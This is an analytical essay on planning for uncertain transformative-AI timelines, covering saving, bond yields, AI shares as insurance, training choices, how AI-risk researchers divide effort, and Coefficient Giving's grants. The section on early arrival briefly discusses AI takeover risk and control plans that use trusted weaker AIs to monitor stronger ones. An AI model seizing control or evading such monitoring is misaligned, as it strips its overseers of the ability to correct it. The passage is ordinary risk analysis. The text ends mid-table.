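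Workers don't seem to be saving more as a precaution. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) found that American workers' fears of losing a job to AI rose sharply between December 2024 and December 2025. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* reports that the worried workers expected to save less, although its researchers had thought they might save more as a hedge. People who are struggling with prices, or who expect to lose their job soon, may have nothing to spare, so saving less need not mean that they expect abundance or doom.

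### What bond markets reveal

If enough savers changed their plans because of AI, interest rates would move. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used this to estimate what investors believe. People who expect to be much richer later want to spend more now, and people who expect to die see little reason to save. Either way they lend less and borrow more, which pushes up real interest rates, the rates left after inflation. With logarithmic utility, the standard growth model gives roughly

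real interest rate = impatience + expected growth + yearly chance of extinction.

If people's impatience is 1 per cent a year and growth is 30 per cent, the real interest rate would be 31 per cent. At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6 per cent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. They thought market rates implied that arrival within ten years was especially unlikely.

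Interest rates should move much less if people think transformative AI is moderately likely than if they are certain it is coming. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) put two sets of forecasts into a similar model, one from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus, and assumed 30 per cent growth after transformative AI arrives. The 30-year rate was about 6 to 7 per cent, while the one-year rate stayed near 3 per cent. Anyone who believes this theory should therefore watch long-term rates.

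The argument depends on growth raising interest rates, but earlier studies had found a weak or even negative link. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish measured real rates in many countries using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected inflation, and found that countries with higher expected growth had higher real rates. Their June 2026 version also allows for the possibility that people who are unsure how much they will have later may save more as a precaution, which would lower rates.

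Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) contains the further objection that growth can bring new and better goods as well as more of the old ones. If AI invents a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, people may want more money in the future, not less, and would save for it.

Maresca found that how much households save also depends on who will own the AI. In his 2025 model, AI replaces all human labour, and each household's share of the AI workforce depends on its wealth at that moment. Households compete for larger shares by saving about 80 per cent of output at first, a figure Maresca admits is extreme, and one-year interest rates reach 10 to 16 per cent. Nobody gets ahead, because everyone saves equally. When wealth doesn't affect a household's share, households with the same beliefs about timing spend more than the economy produces for the first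 5 to 12 years.

In a later model by Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The rate falls because AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people who set the price of safe bonds expect to have less, so they accept low returns. According to Blockworks, Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

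*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; July 2026 version) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

To test whether the fall could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. After correcting for testing many kinds of bond, they found that the fall was statistically significant over 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.039) but not over 30 (p = 0.132). They then divided the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters afterwards moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases followed by an earlier date, and for those it was significant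 over both periods.

The standard theory implies that good AI news made investors expect slower growth, or a smaller chance of either extinction or limitless plenty. The implied changes are hard to believe, since growth expectations alone could explain the result only if the 30 releases together had cut expected annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. Maresca's second model offers another explanation. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that AI growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, but Andrews and Farboodi found little movement in the price of insurance against an American default. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones. Investors seem to take AI seriously, but bond yields don't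 show which future they expect.

In March, economists were still trying to explain why interest rates were low. That month, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) discussed why rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

The worker can still learn something from low interest rates. Suppose low rates are half as likely before abundance or catastrophe as before an ordinary future, as Chow and colleagues' theory suggests, but just as likely before lost wages, as in Maresca's second model. Starting from the equal three-way split, the worker's credence in transformative AI falls from 30 to 22 per cent. But the best amount to save rises from 25 to 28, because most of the lost probability comes from futures in which savings are worthless.

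### "If you believed it, you would bet"

Sceptics often ask why people who expect transformative AI aren't borrowing heavily or betting against the bond market. The first reason, for someone who thinks it only moderately likely, is that they would gain little from borrowing. Suppose the worker sees a 20 per cent chance that repaying a loan in 30 years won't matter, because of either abundance or catastrophe. Owing £125 is then no worse to them than owing £100 for certain, so they could justify paying about three-quarters of a percentage point more interest a year than a sceptic would. The interest rate on most personal loans exceeds the government's borrowing rate by far more than that.

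Debt is also most dangerous if wages disappear. In the saving model, a worker who faces a 60 per cent chance that savings become worthless and no chance of losing wages should borrow 7. If one percentage point of probability moves from the ordinary future to the one with lost wages, the same worker should save 3. Logarithmic utility exaggerates this effect because it makes total poverty infinitely bad, but a family with no wages and a large debt would be in serious trouble under any reasonable assumption.

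Betting against bonds means borrowing a bond, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. If the real yield on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rises from 2 to 5 per cent, its price falls by 58 per cent, so a bet against £100 of bonds earns £58 before costs. If the yield instead falls to 1 per cent, the bet loses £34. A fall of 0.1 percentage points, about the size that Andrews and Farboodi found around AI releases, loses £3.

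The bet pays off when other investors come to share the worker's view, which may take a long time. Until then, the worker has to keep paying to hold the position and cover any losses, and could run out of money in 2032 even if transformative AI arrives in 2040 as they predicted. Investors also have to change their minds early enough for the winnings to be useful. If they recognise a catastrophe only a week before it happens, the worker has a week to use the money. If AI brings abundance instead, the winnings add little to a life that is already comfortable.

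Money would be most useful if wages collapsed, but in Maresca's second model interest rates are close to zero then, so a bet on higher rates would lose. A household can therefore take transformative AI seriously and still reasonably refuse the bet. The challenge is stronger against someone who is nearly certain of an early catastrophe but still pays into a pension they can't touch for decades, though Soares, at least, has acted on his beliefs.

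### AI shares as insurance

Shares in AI companies are a better hedge against lost wages, because they could rise as wages fall. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this kind of hedge. Chen set the assumptions, and AI agents wrote most of the paper. In the main example, an AI breakthrough raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household spends a quarter less. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15 to 32 per cent. Their dividends grow to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' dividends grow to 1.2 times theirs.

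If share prices rise in line with dividends, a worker with £25,000 in a fund that tracks the whole market, 15 per cent of it in AI shares, would end up with £37,500. Doubling the AI part to 30 per cent would bring the total to £45,000. Even the ordinary fund therefore provides some insurance.

The extra insurance may be overpriced. In the model, if investors see a 1 per cent chance of such a breakthrough each year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends, about double the 13.3 times for other shares. A worker who sees a 10 per cent chance of losing wages before retirement is assuming a chance of about 0.3 per cent a year. At that level, AI shares in the model are worth only about 10 to 40 per cent more than others, relative to their dividends, so this worker would not want to pay double.

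The hedge is also incomplete because ordinary savers can't buy the assets that may gain the most: founders' stakes, most shares in private companies, and shares in companies that don't exist yet. AI shares could fall a long way if AI disappoints. A software engineer at an AI company could then lose both their job and their savings, so they have less reason than a bookkeeper to buy more AI shares.

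Governments could provide protection that households can't buy. In an extreme case in Chen's paper, the economy grows tenfold but household spending halves. A 30 per cent tax on the AI owners' gains would raise household spending to 3.5 times its original level, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the revenue. Whether workers end up poorer or much richer may therefore depend as much on politics as on AI.

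### What to train for

A 30 per cent chance of transformative AI over 32 years, spread evenly, is about 1.1 per cent a year, or about 4 per cent over a four-year course. After a two-year course, the worker can expect to use the qualification for about 25 years instead of 30. That reduces the value of the training by about a sixth, which is rarely enough to turn a very good course into a bad one. Someone with Ord's timeline, which puts the chance at about 20 per cent over the next five years, has much more reason to avoid long training.

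AI can also transform one occupation long before it transforms the world. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for early signs of this in payroll records covering several million American workers. In the August 2026 revision, they found no evidence of widespread job losses. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

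The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to replace their own work, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where they use it to support that work. Jobs that depend on practical experience did better than those that depend on knowledge people can write down, though the evidence that this explains the pattern is weaker.

Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates for the original finding. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap remains when they account for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked. But some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early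 indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

According to SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. Brookings, a Washington think tank, says research on AI and jobs is at a very early stage. The evidence is a reason for caution about entering an exposed occupation, but it is too weak to justify leaving one where a worker is already established.

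A worker can also reduce the risk by treating training as a series of smaller decisions. Suppose a four-year course costs £20,000 a year in fees and lost pay. The qualification will be worth £120,000 over a career unless AI takes over the occupation, which has a 30 per cent chance and would make it worthless. A worker who finishes the course whatever happens can expect to gain

0.7 × £120,000 − £80,000 = £4,000.

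If the outlook becomes clear after the first year, a worker who can leave at that point expects to gain

0.7 × £40,000 − 0.3 × £20,000 = £22,000.

The freedom to leave has an option value of £18,000 if all of the bad outcomes are visible after a year, but real evidence is rarely that clear. If only half of them are visible by then, the expected gain falls to £13,000, which is still more than three times the gain from committing to all four years. If all of them are visible and the first year also earns a certificate worth £10,000 in other work, the expected gain rises to £25,000.

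These figures are a reason to prefer courses with useful intermediate qualifications, and apprenticeships that pay people while they learn, over courses whose whole reward comes at the end, particularly if graduates then have to compete for junior jobs in an exposed occupation. A qualification should also be worth having if AI progress is slow, because the worker would then use it longest. The possibility of lost wages is another reason to prefer work that pays well now over work that promises high pay in 20 years.

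A 35-year-old who retrains may face some of the same problems as a 22-year-old, because both would be competing for junior positions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped workers by age, so their strong results for people in their late thirties mostly describe workers who already had experience. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring rather than from people leaving or losing their jobs, so someone who gives up a secure job to study could find it hard to get hired again. Part-time study takes longer, but the worker keeps earning and can stop at the end of any term.

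## People working on AI risk dividing their effort between early and late arrival

People who work on AI risk hope to change how transformative AI goes, so they need to know both when it might arrive and in which futures their work would make the most difference. A researcher could spend the next year testing safeguards on the AI models of 2027 or start a doctorate that will be useful from about 2032, but few people have time to do both well.

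### Probability times leverage

Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if a given timeline turns out to be correct. Someone deciding where to put their next year of work should multiply each timeline's probability by its leverage and focus on the timeline with the highest result.

Suppose a research group gives early arrival a probability of 30 per cent and late arrival 70 per cent. A year of work aimed at early arrival would remove three units of risk if AI does come early, because few other people are ready for it. A year aimed at late arrival would remove one unit if AI comes late. If each kind of work is useless in the other future, the expected results are:

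- Early: 0.3 × 3 = 0.9
- Late: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

The group should work on early arrival, even though it thinks late arrival is more than twice as likely. Working on late arrival would be better if early work had less than about 2.3 times the leverage of late work.

The AI risk field should prepare for late arrival as well as early, because people do the most useful work first and each further year of work achieves less. If every doubling of effort on a timeline adds the same amount of good, the field should split its effort 0.9 to 0.7, or 56 per cent for early arrival and 44 per cent for late.

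Some work also helps in both futures. If work aimed at early arrival had only twice the leverage of work aimed at late arrival, the late-arrival work would have the higher expected result, 0.7 to 0.6. But if the early-arrival work still removed half a unit of risk when AI came late, its expected result would rise to 0.95. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt relies partly on this point in a comment on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Greenblatt expects work aimed at early arrival to transfer well to later dates, and work aimed at late arrival to transfer less well to earlier ones.

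### The argument for favouring early arrival

People who favour working on early arrival usually argue first that it is neglected. If transformative AI comes in 2027, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each of them will have contributed a large share of the total effort. By 2035, governments and charities will have had years to notice the problem and spend money on it.

They also expect early arrival to carry a higher risk of takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. Early arrival probably means fast progress, which leaves less time to find and fix mistakes. Many plans for controlling a powerful AI use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor it, and those plans work less well if capabilities jump. A higher risk also leaves more room to reduce it.

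Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that early arrival is easier to plan for, because the technology, companies and governments will be much like today's. Preparing for it also leaves more room to change plans, since someone who prepares for 2028 has time to make a new plan if AI arrives later, while someone who prepares for 2040 may not if it arrives sooner. This advantage is smaller for work that cannot be rushed later, such as building a research community.

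The division of effort also depends on how dangerous a person thinks AI is. Suppose early arrival has a 20 per cent probability and would bring a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, while late arrival would bring a 5 per cent chance. The total risk is 12 per cent, and two-thirds of it comes from early arrival. A more pessimistic person might put the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent if AI comes early and 60 per cent if it comes late. That person could reasonably focus on late arrival, where extra effort is more likely to prevent a catastrophe.

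### What a prevented takeover is worth

The argument so far treats every prevented takeover as equally valuable. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill, drops that assumption. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 world, one of today's leading American companies very likely develops transformative AI first, and most governments and industries have barely adopted AI. In the 2035 world, the United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance of leading instead. By 2045 the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and AI has been part of ordinary life for years. Taylor and MacAskill also expect progress after automation to be slower in the later worlds, which would give institutions more time to react.

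They calculate the value of work against takeover as

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if no takeover happens.

They assume that nearly all of the future's value lies in the chance of reaching something close to the best possible future. Each of them estimates that value by multiplying the probabilities that four things go right. Every probability is conditional on AI not having taken over and on everything in the rows above having gone well.

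| What has to go right | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything is avoided | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
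| They reason well and cooperate with people who hold other values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's first figure shows how they built some of these numbers. In the 2027 world, Taylor gives the United States an 85 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, and China a 10 per cent chance. A tiny group then seizes control with a probability of 22 per cent in the American case and about 50 per cent in the Chinese one:

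0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.237.

That leaves a 76 per cent chance of avoiding it. If transformative AI arrives later, a coup in the United States is less likely, but China is more likely to lead. Together, these changes make 2035 the best of the three dates.

Taylor's figures make the future worth 29 per cent more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, and MacAskill's make it worth 54 per cent more. Forethought summarises the difference as 30 to 50 per cent. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

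The published advantage of 2035 over 2045 is larger, at 93 per cent for Taylor and 58 per cent for MacAskill, but Taylor's figure appears to be miscalculated. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, while the note gives 0.14. Correcting this would reduce the 93 per cent to 75 per cent and would not affect the comparison with 2027.

The threshold of 1.3 to 1.5 applies when the 2027 and 2035 worlds are equally likely. If 2035 is twice as likely, the person should favour the 2027 world only if they could remove at least 2.6 to 3.1 times as much risk there. If 2027 is twice as likely, they should favour it even if they could remove 23 to 35 per cent less risk there.

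### How far to trust the estimates

Taylor and MacAskill call the work a rough note and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the 2027 world first. They first expected later dates to be better because early arrival seemed so chaotic, but became less sure when they considered how much more influence China might have later. They think the main lesson is the conceptual one that people should count the value of what they save as well as the risk they remove.

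The figures support that caution. Most of the advantage of 2035 comes from the rows on good values and good reasoning. Taylor calls the numbers in both rows guesses, and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the one on reasoning. The rows on concentrated power and other catastrophes alone would make the 2035 world worth only 4 per cent more than the 2027 world for Taylor and 6 per cent more for MacAskill.

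Taylor and MacAskill also disagree about how good the future is likely to be. Taylor's value for 2027 is almost five times MacAskill's, mainly because MacAskill thinks far fewer people have good enough values. MacAskill gives some weight to the view that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism qualify. A reader with a different moral outlook could reasonably fill in the table quite differently.

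New evidence has also changed the probabilities since January. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), written for Forethought, describes a strong shift towards expecting earlier automation of AI research and a moderate shift towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. Earlier automation gives the 2027 world more weight. A likelier explosion has mixed effects on leverage. It would leave more takeover risk to remove, but it would also make it easier for a small group to seize power, which would reduce the value of the future saved by preventing an AI takeover.

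### Researchers, funders and different kinds of work

Taylor and MacAskill give different advice to people who can do the work themselves and people who pay for it. An experienced researcher or policymaker can start today. If AI research is automated in 2027, such people will probably be in short supply, and they may well be able to remove enough extra risk to pass the 1.3 to 1.5 threshold.

Forethought, by contrast, advises funders concerned with takeover to concentrate on dates closer to 2035, partly because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. New organisations need time to hire and train staff. The effective altruism community, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. If its resources kept growing at that pace for eight years, they would be about two to six times as large. Slower progress might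 also create a long period in which funders could pay for AI researchers that are as capable as people but still under human control. Unlike human staff, these systems could be copied as soon as one could do the job.

The advice changes again for people who want to improve the future in other ways, for example by preventing a human coup that uses AI or by helping the public reason better. Their work matters only if AI does not take over, so its value is

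improvement in the future × chance that no takeover happens.

A project that would raise the value of a future without AI takeover by 10 points is worth 5 points if the chance of takeover is 50 per cent and 8 points if it is 20 per cent. Taylor and MacAskill expect takeover to be less likely if transformative AI arrives later, because society will have had more time to learn and prepare. But they note that today's AI systems learn from human writing, which may make it unusually easy to give them human values, and a later kind of AI might lack that advantage.

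They are also unsure whether improving the future will be easier later. Researchers will understand the problems better but may have less influence. Many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading companies, and they would have less access to a project run by a government, especially China's. Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people doing this work focus on AI arriving more than ten years from now. Greenblatt considers this the best argument against focusing on early dates, but is not persuaded that the work deserves a large share of the field's effort or that it has more leverage later.

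### Who hedges too little and who may hedge too much

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord considers how to plan for the whole range of dates when transformative AI might arrive. One mistake he considers common in policy is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date is convenient. A minister who hears that AI might arrive in 2 years or in 20 may assume 20 and carry on as before.

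The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty clears. Ord thinks it is very unlikely to clear until transformative AI is almost here, when governments will have time only for hurried and blunt measures. Waiting is therefore one of the worst options for a minister.

Both mistakes leave the wider world unprepared for early arrival. Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world would be least prepared.

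He suspects that specialists in AI risk already do this, and that some are betting on early arrival instead of hedging. He sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, but admits it is hard to know how the whole field divides its effort.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, has the opposite worry, that most people doing nontechnical work on AI safety are not pursuing plans likely to pay off within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic would like them to press AI companies or the government of California for a pause or a much slower pace, or to be ready to lobby Washington after a major incident. Jurkovic thinks the median date for superintelligence could be in early 2028 if nobody slows development.

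Ord and Jurkovic could both be right. Ord worries that too few projects take five years or more, and Jurkovic worries that too few finish within a year. A field made up mostly of two- and three-year projects would have both problems.

Specialists who plan only for early arrival could also make themselves less effective later. Ord points out that by 2035 the leading companies and the core technology could be different, China could have its own advanced chip industry, and large job losses could have made strict AI laws popular. People who had compromised their principles to please today's companies and politicians might have done so for nothing, and those who had warned of imminent superintelligence might be ignored. Ord therefore advises specialists to stay open to policies that look impossible today, avoid claims that would discredit them if AI came late, and spend less time following daily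 AI news.

### The discount on slow projects

Many valuable projects take years to produce results. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and Ord estimates that the organisation has had thousands of times the impact he could have had alone. When the political scientist Allan Dafoe told Ord about AI governance ten years ago, Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field.

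Ord's main example is a book. He had hesitated to write *The Precipice*, about threats to humanity's future, because he feared that AGI was too close. Many people working on those threats have since told him that it inspired them. He later thought it was too late to write another, but now considers that argument weaker than it seemed. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and reach readers. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps

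1 − 0.2 = 0.8, or 80 per cent of its expected value.

The forecasts of November 2026 would make the discount larger. The table shows discounts of 40 and 60 per cent, assuming that the book is worthless if AI comes first. The third column shows how valuable the book would have to be, if it came out in time, to match a project that has its effect immediately. The last column adds the assumption that the immediate project is worth 50 per cent more because AI safety is so neglected now. Ord says this neglect can matter more than the risk of being late.

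| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Value the book keeps | Value needed to match an immediate project | Value needed if neglect adds 50 per cent to the immediate project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 times | 1.9 times |
| 40% | 60% | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 60% | 40% | 2.5 times | 3.75 times |

At 20 per cent, a writer with a good idea for a book should usually write it. At 60 per cent, the book has to be much better than the alternatives, though some books would be. Ord guesses that if a person's best option would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after they allow for AI, because the best option is often several times as good as the next one. His guess depends on his own forecast, so someone who expects AI sooner should lower it.

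No November forecast gives exactly 40 or 60 per cent for Ord's threshold. Lifland and colleagues put roughly even odds on AI outperforming top experts before 2028. Someone who accepted that forecast, expected no deliberate slowdown and thought such AI would transform the world quickly would probably put the five-year chance above 60 per cent. If they put it at 80 per cent, the book would keep a fifth of its value and would have to be five times as good as an immediate project to match it. Someone who gave the forecast some weight but also expected delays might choose 40 per cent.

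The discount also depends on when a project's benefits arrive. With Ord's dates, a ten-year project that pays off only at the end keeps a little under 60 per cent of its value. If it instead delivered a third of its benefits after three years, a third after five and the rest after ten, it would keep about 76 per cent. A doctoral student can reduce the discount by publishing useful papers along the way, and an author can do so by publishing chapters as essays.

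A slow project can be the right choice even if its author later regrets it. Ord accepts a one-in-five chance that he would regret writing a book because it came too late. If the book has a higher expected value than anything else he could do, the possible regret is not a good reason to give it up.

### Specialised people in a balanced field

Two people who agree on how likely transformative AI is to arrive by any given date can still have good reason to prepare for different dates, because one may have more influence if it comes early and the other if it comes late. Delaney suggests that people in AI companies and important government posts should concentrate on very early arrival, and that secondary-school pupils should concentrate on later dates, when they will have more skill and influence.

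For example, an engineer at an AI company and a student might both think early and late arrival are equally likely. With a year of work, the engineer could remove 6 units of risk if AI comes early or 2 if it comes late, while the student could remove 1 unit if it comes early or 3 if it comes late.

| How they spend the year | Engineer's expected result | Student's expected result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
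| Both divide their time equally | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Engineer prepares for early arrival, student for late | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

If people working on AI risk each specialise in either early or late arrival, they achieve 50 per cent more than if they each split their time, and together they still cover both. The gain could be greater in practice, because someone who switches between the two every few months seldom becomes an expert in either.

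Delaney tentatively suggests that people who want a single date to plan around use the date by which they think transformative AI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving. On Ord's distribution that is around late 2032, about five years before the median. Delaney calls this very simplistic, and it would work badly if everyone followed it, because a field that planned only for 2032 would be poorly prepared for AI arriving in either 2028 or 2045.

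A person choosing a specialism therefore needs to know what others are doing. In the research group's example, the ideal division was 56 per cent of effort on early arrival and 44 per cent on late. If 80 per cent of the field already worked on early arrival, the next person would do about three times as much good by working on late arrival. If only 30 per cent did, working on early arrival would do three times as much good. Ord and Jurkovic's disagreement about what specialists are doing now can therefore matter as much as a disagreement about dates. Delaney suggests studying how the field divides its effort.

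When forecasts shorten, as they did in November, the field can shift effort towards preparing for early arrival without everyone changing jobs. Those who would gain the most leverage and lose the least by moving should move first, such as a policy adviser who is between projects and already has contacts at the leading companies. A doctoral student with three years left and no such contacts may do more good by finishing the degree.

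## A foundation that funds both AI safety and global health

Unlike a person, who has only one career, a large foundation can prepare for several futures at once by paying for the work of thousands of people. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, supports AI safety research. It also supports work planned mostly on the assumption that the world will go on much as before, such as handing out bed nets and vaccinating children. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

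In 2026, Coefficient Giving greatly increased its spending on both AI safety and global health. A donor who was sure that transformative AI was about to arrive might spend everything on safety this year, while one who was sure it was many decades away might ignore AI and spread health grants evenly over a lifetime.

### What Coefficient Giving did in 2026

Coefficient Giving originally planned to give $175 million in 2026 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that save and improve the most lives per dollar (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). In July 2026, it announced that it would give $1 billion instead, and described the increase as a one-off surge (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026).

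The surge is now due to last at least three years. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced on 30 November that GiveWell would receive another $1.5 billion for its core work in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028. Grants have so far been much smaller than commitments. By that date, Coefficient had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, for about $373 million.

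Spending on AI safety grew almost as quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

In 2025, Claire Zabel launched a team at Coefficient to work out what the organization should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge across different possible arrival dates. The head of this work has come to expect transformative AI sooner, but thinks most of the grants are worth making even if it arrives late.

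Coefficient Giving also invited applications for $10 million to $30 million of grants on what transformative AI would mean for health and poverty. Its *Request for Proposals* describes several possible futures. AI might compress decades of medical discovery into a few years, leaving clinical trials, regulators and clinics as the bottlenecks. It might make ending poverty affordable, or automate the call centre and software work that poor countries had hoped would make them richer. Suitable projects include building trial networks in poor countries and designing taxes for governments that can no longer raise much from wages. Coefficient excluded projects that only use AI as a tool in health or education, which it funds elsewhere.

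These grants would cost less than 1 per cent of the $4.5 billion that Coefficient has committed to GiveWell for 2026 to 2028. If they made that spending even 1 per cent more effective, they would pay for themselves.

### The reasons it gave

Coefficient Giving ranked its reasons for spending faster on global health. The most important was that it expected both Good Ventures and other donors to have much more to give in future. Rapid progress in AI came second, and Good Ventures' long-standing preference for giving sooner came third.

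For AI safety, the first reason for spending faster was shorter timelines, and the second was the expected influx of new money. In November, the first reason Reid gave for spending faster on global health was that Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to give faster. He said the reasoning was largely the same as in July, but his explanation of the faster spending did not mention AI's capabilities.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Semafor that AI fortunes would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he put at four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). His projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic has since done so, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a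 Charitable Windfall*.

A sceptic about transformative AI could still accept the main reason for spending faster on health. That reason only requires AI companies to remain very valuable, which they could do by selling a useful but normal technology.

### What a funding bar measures

Coefficient compares the good its health grants do to the good of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Until July, its bar was about 2,000x, so each dollar granted had to do about as much good as giving $2,000 to such a person. It then lowered the bar to about 1,000x, its level in 2022 and 2023.

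A health programme meets the new bar if it saves a year of healthy life for $100. Under the old bar, Coefficient would have paid at most $50. It thus values a healthy year at 100,000 units. On the logarithmic scale from the household example, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone living on $500 a year as to someone living on $50,000. A grant at the new bar must therefore do ten times as much good as giving the same amount in cash to the person living on $500.

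A funder whose budget grows has to lower its threshold, because it has already funded the best programmes. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that GiveWell sets its threshold so that it expects to be able to fund everything it finds above that level. Earlier in 2026, it lowered the threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times. GiveWell estimates that this may lead to about $90 million in grants it might not otherwise have made, though most of its programmes still score well above the threshold.

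Coefficient wants its own bar for funding a grant to equal GiveWell's. Suppose GiveWell's next grant would do 1,300 units of good per dollar and the weakest grant that Coefficient makes itself does 1,000. Moving a dollar from that grant to GiveWell would gain 300 units. As more money moved, GiveWell would have to fund weaker programmes and Coefficient would drop its own weakest grants, until the gap closed. The marginal returns (the good done by one more dollar in each place) would then be equal, and moving more money in either direction would reduce the total good done.

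Coefficient and GiveWell set their bars in different units. Coefficient estimated in December 2025 that 9x on GiveWell's scale equals about 2,000x on its own, so GiveWell's threshold of 6x equals about 1,330x, well above Coefficient's new bar. If GiveWell doesn't lower its threshold further, Coefficient will consider giving it more money or raising its own bar.

The conversion rate is uncertain enough to reverse this conclusion. Coefficient Giving had just revised it by 44 per cent in GiveWell's favour. At the old rate, GiveWell's threshold would be worth about 930x, slightly below Coefficient's bar, and there would be no reason to move more money to GiveWell. Most of the revision came from a new comparison of the two organisations' methods, in which Coefficient's researchers rated a sample of their own grants about three times as highly as GiveWell's researchers did. Coefficient gave both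 views equal weight. It also warns readers not to take such estimates literally.

### Why a richer future is a reason to spend now

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) argues that donors as a group do the most good by smoothing their spending over time. If other donors will give much more later, a foundation with cash today should give more of it today.

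Suppose a foundation has $200 million to spend over two periods, and other donors give $50 million in the first. Suppose also that each doubling of total spending in a period adds the same amount of good. If the foundation knows that the others will give $150 million in the second period, it should spend $150 million now and $50 million later, so that total spending is $200 million in each period. The table shows how the best plan changes with how much the others give in the second period.

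| What other donors give later | Best amount for the foundation to spend now |
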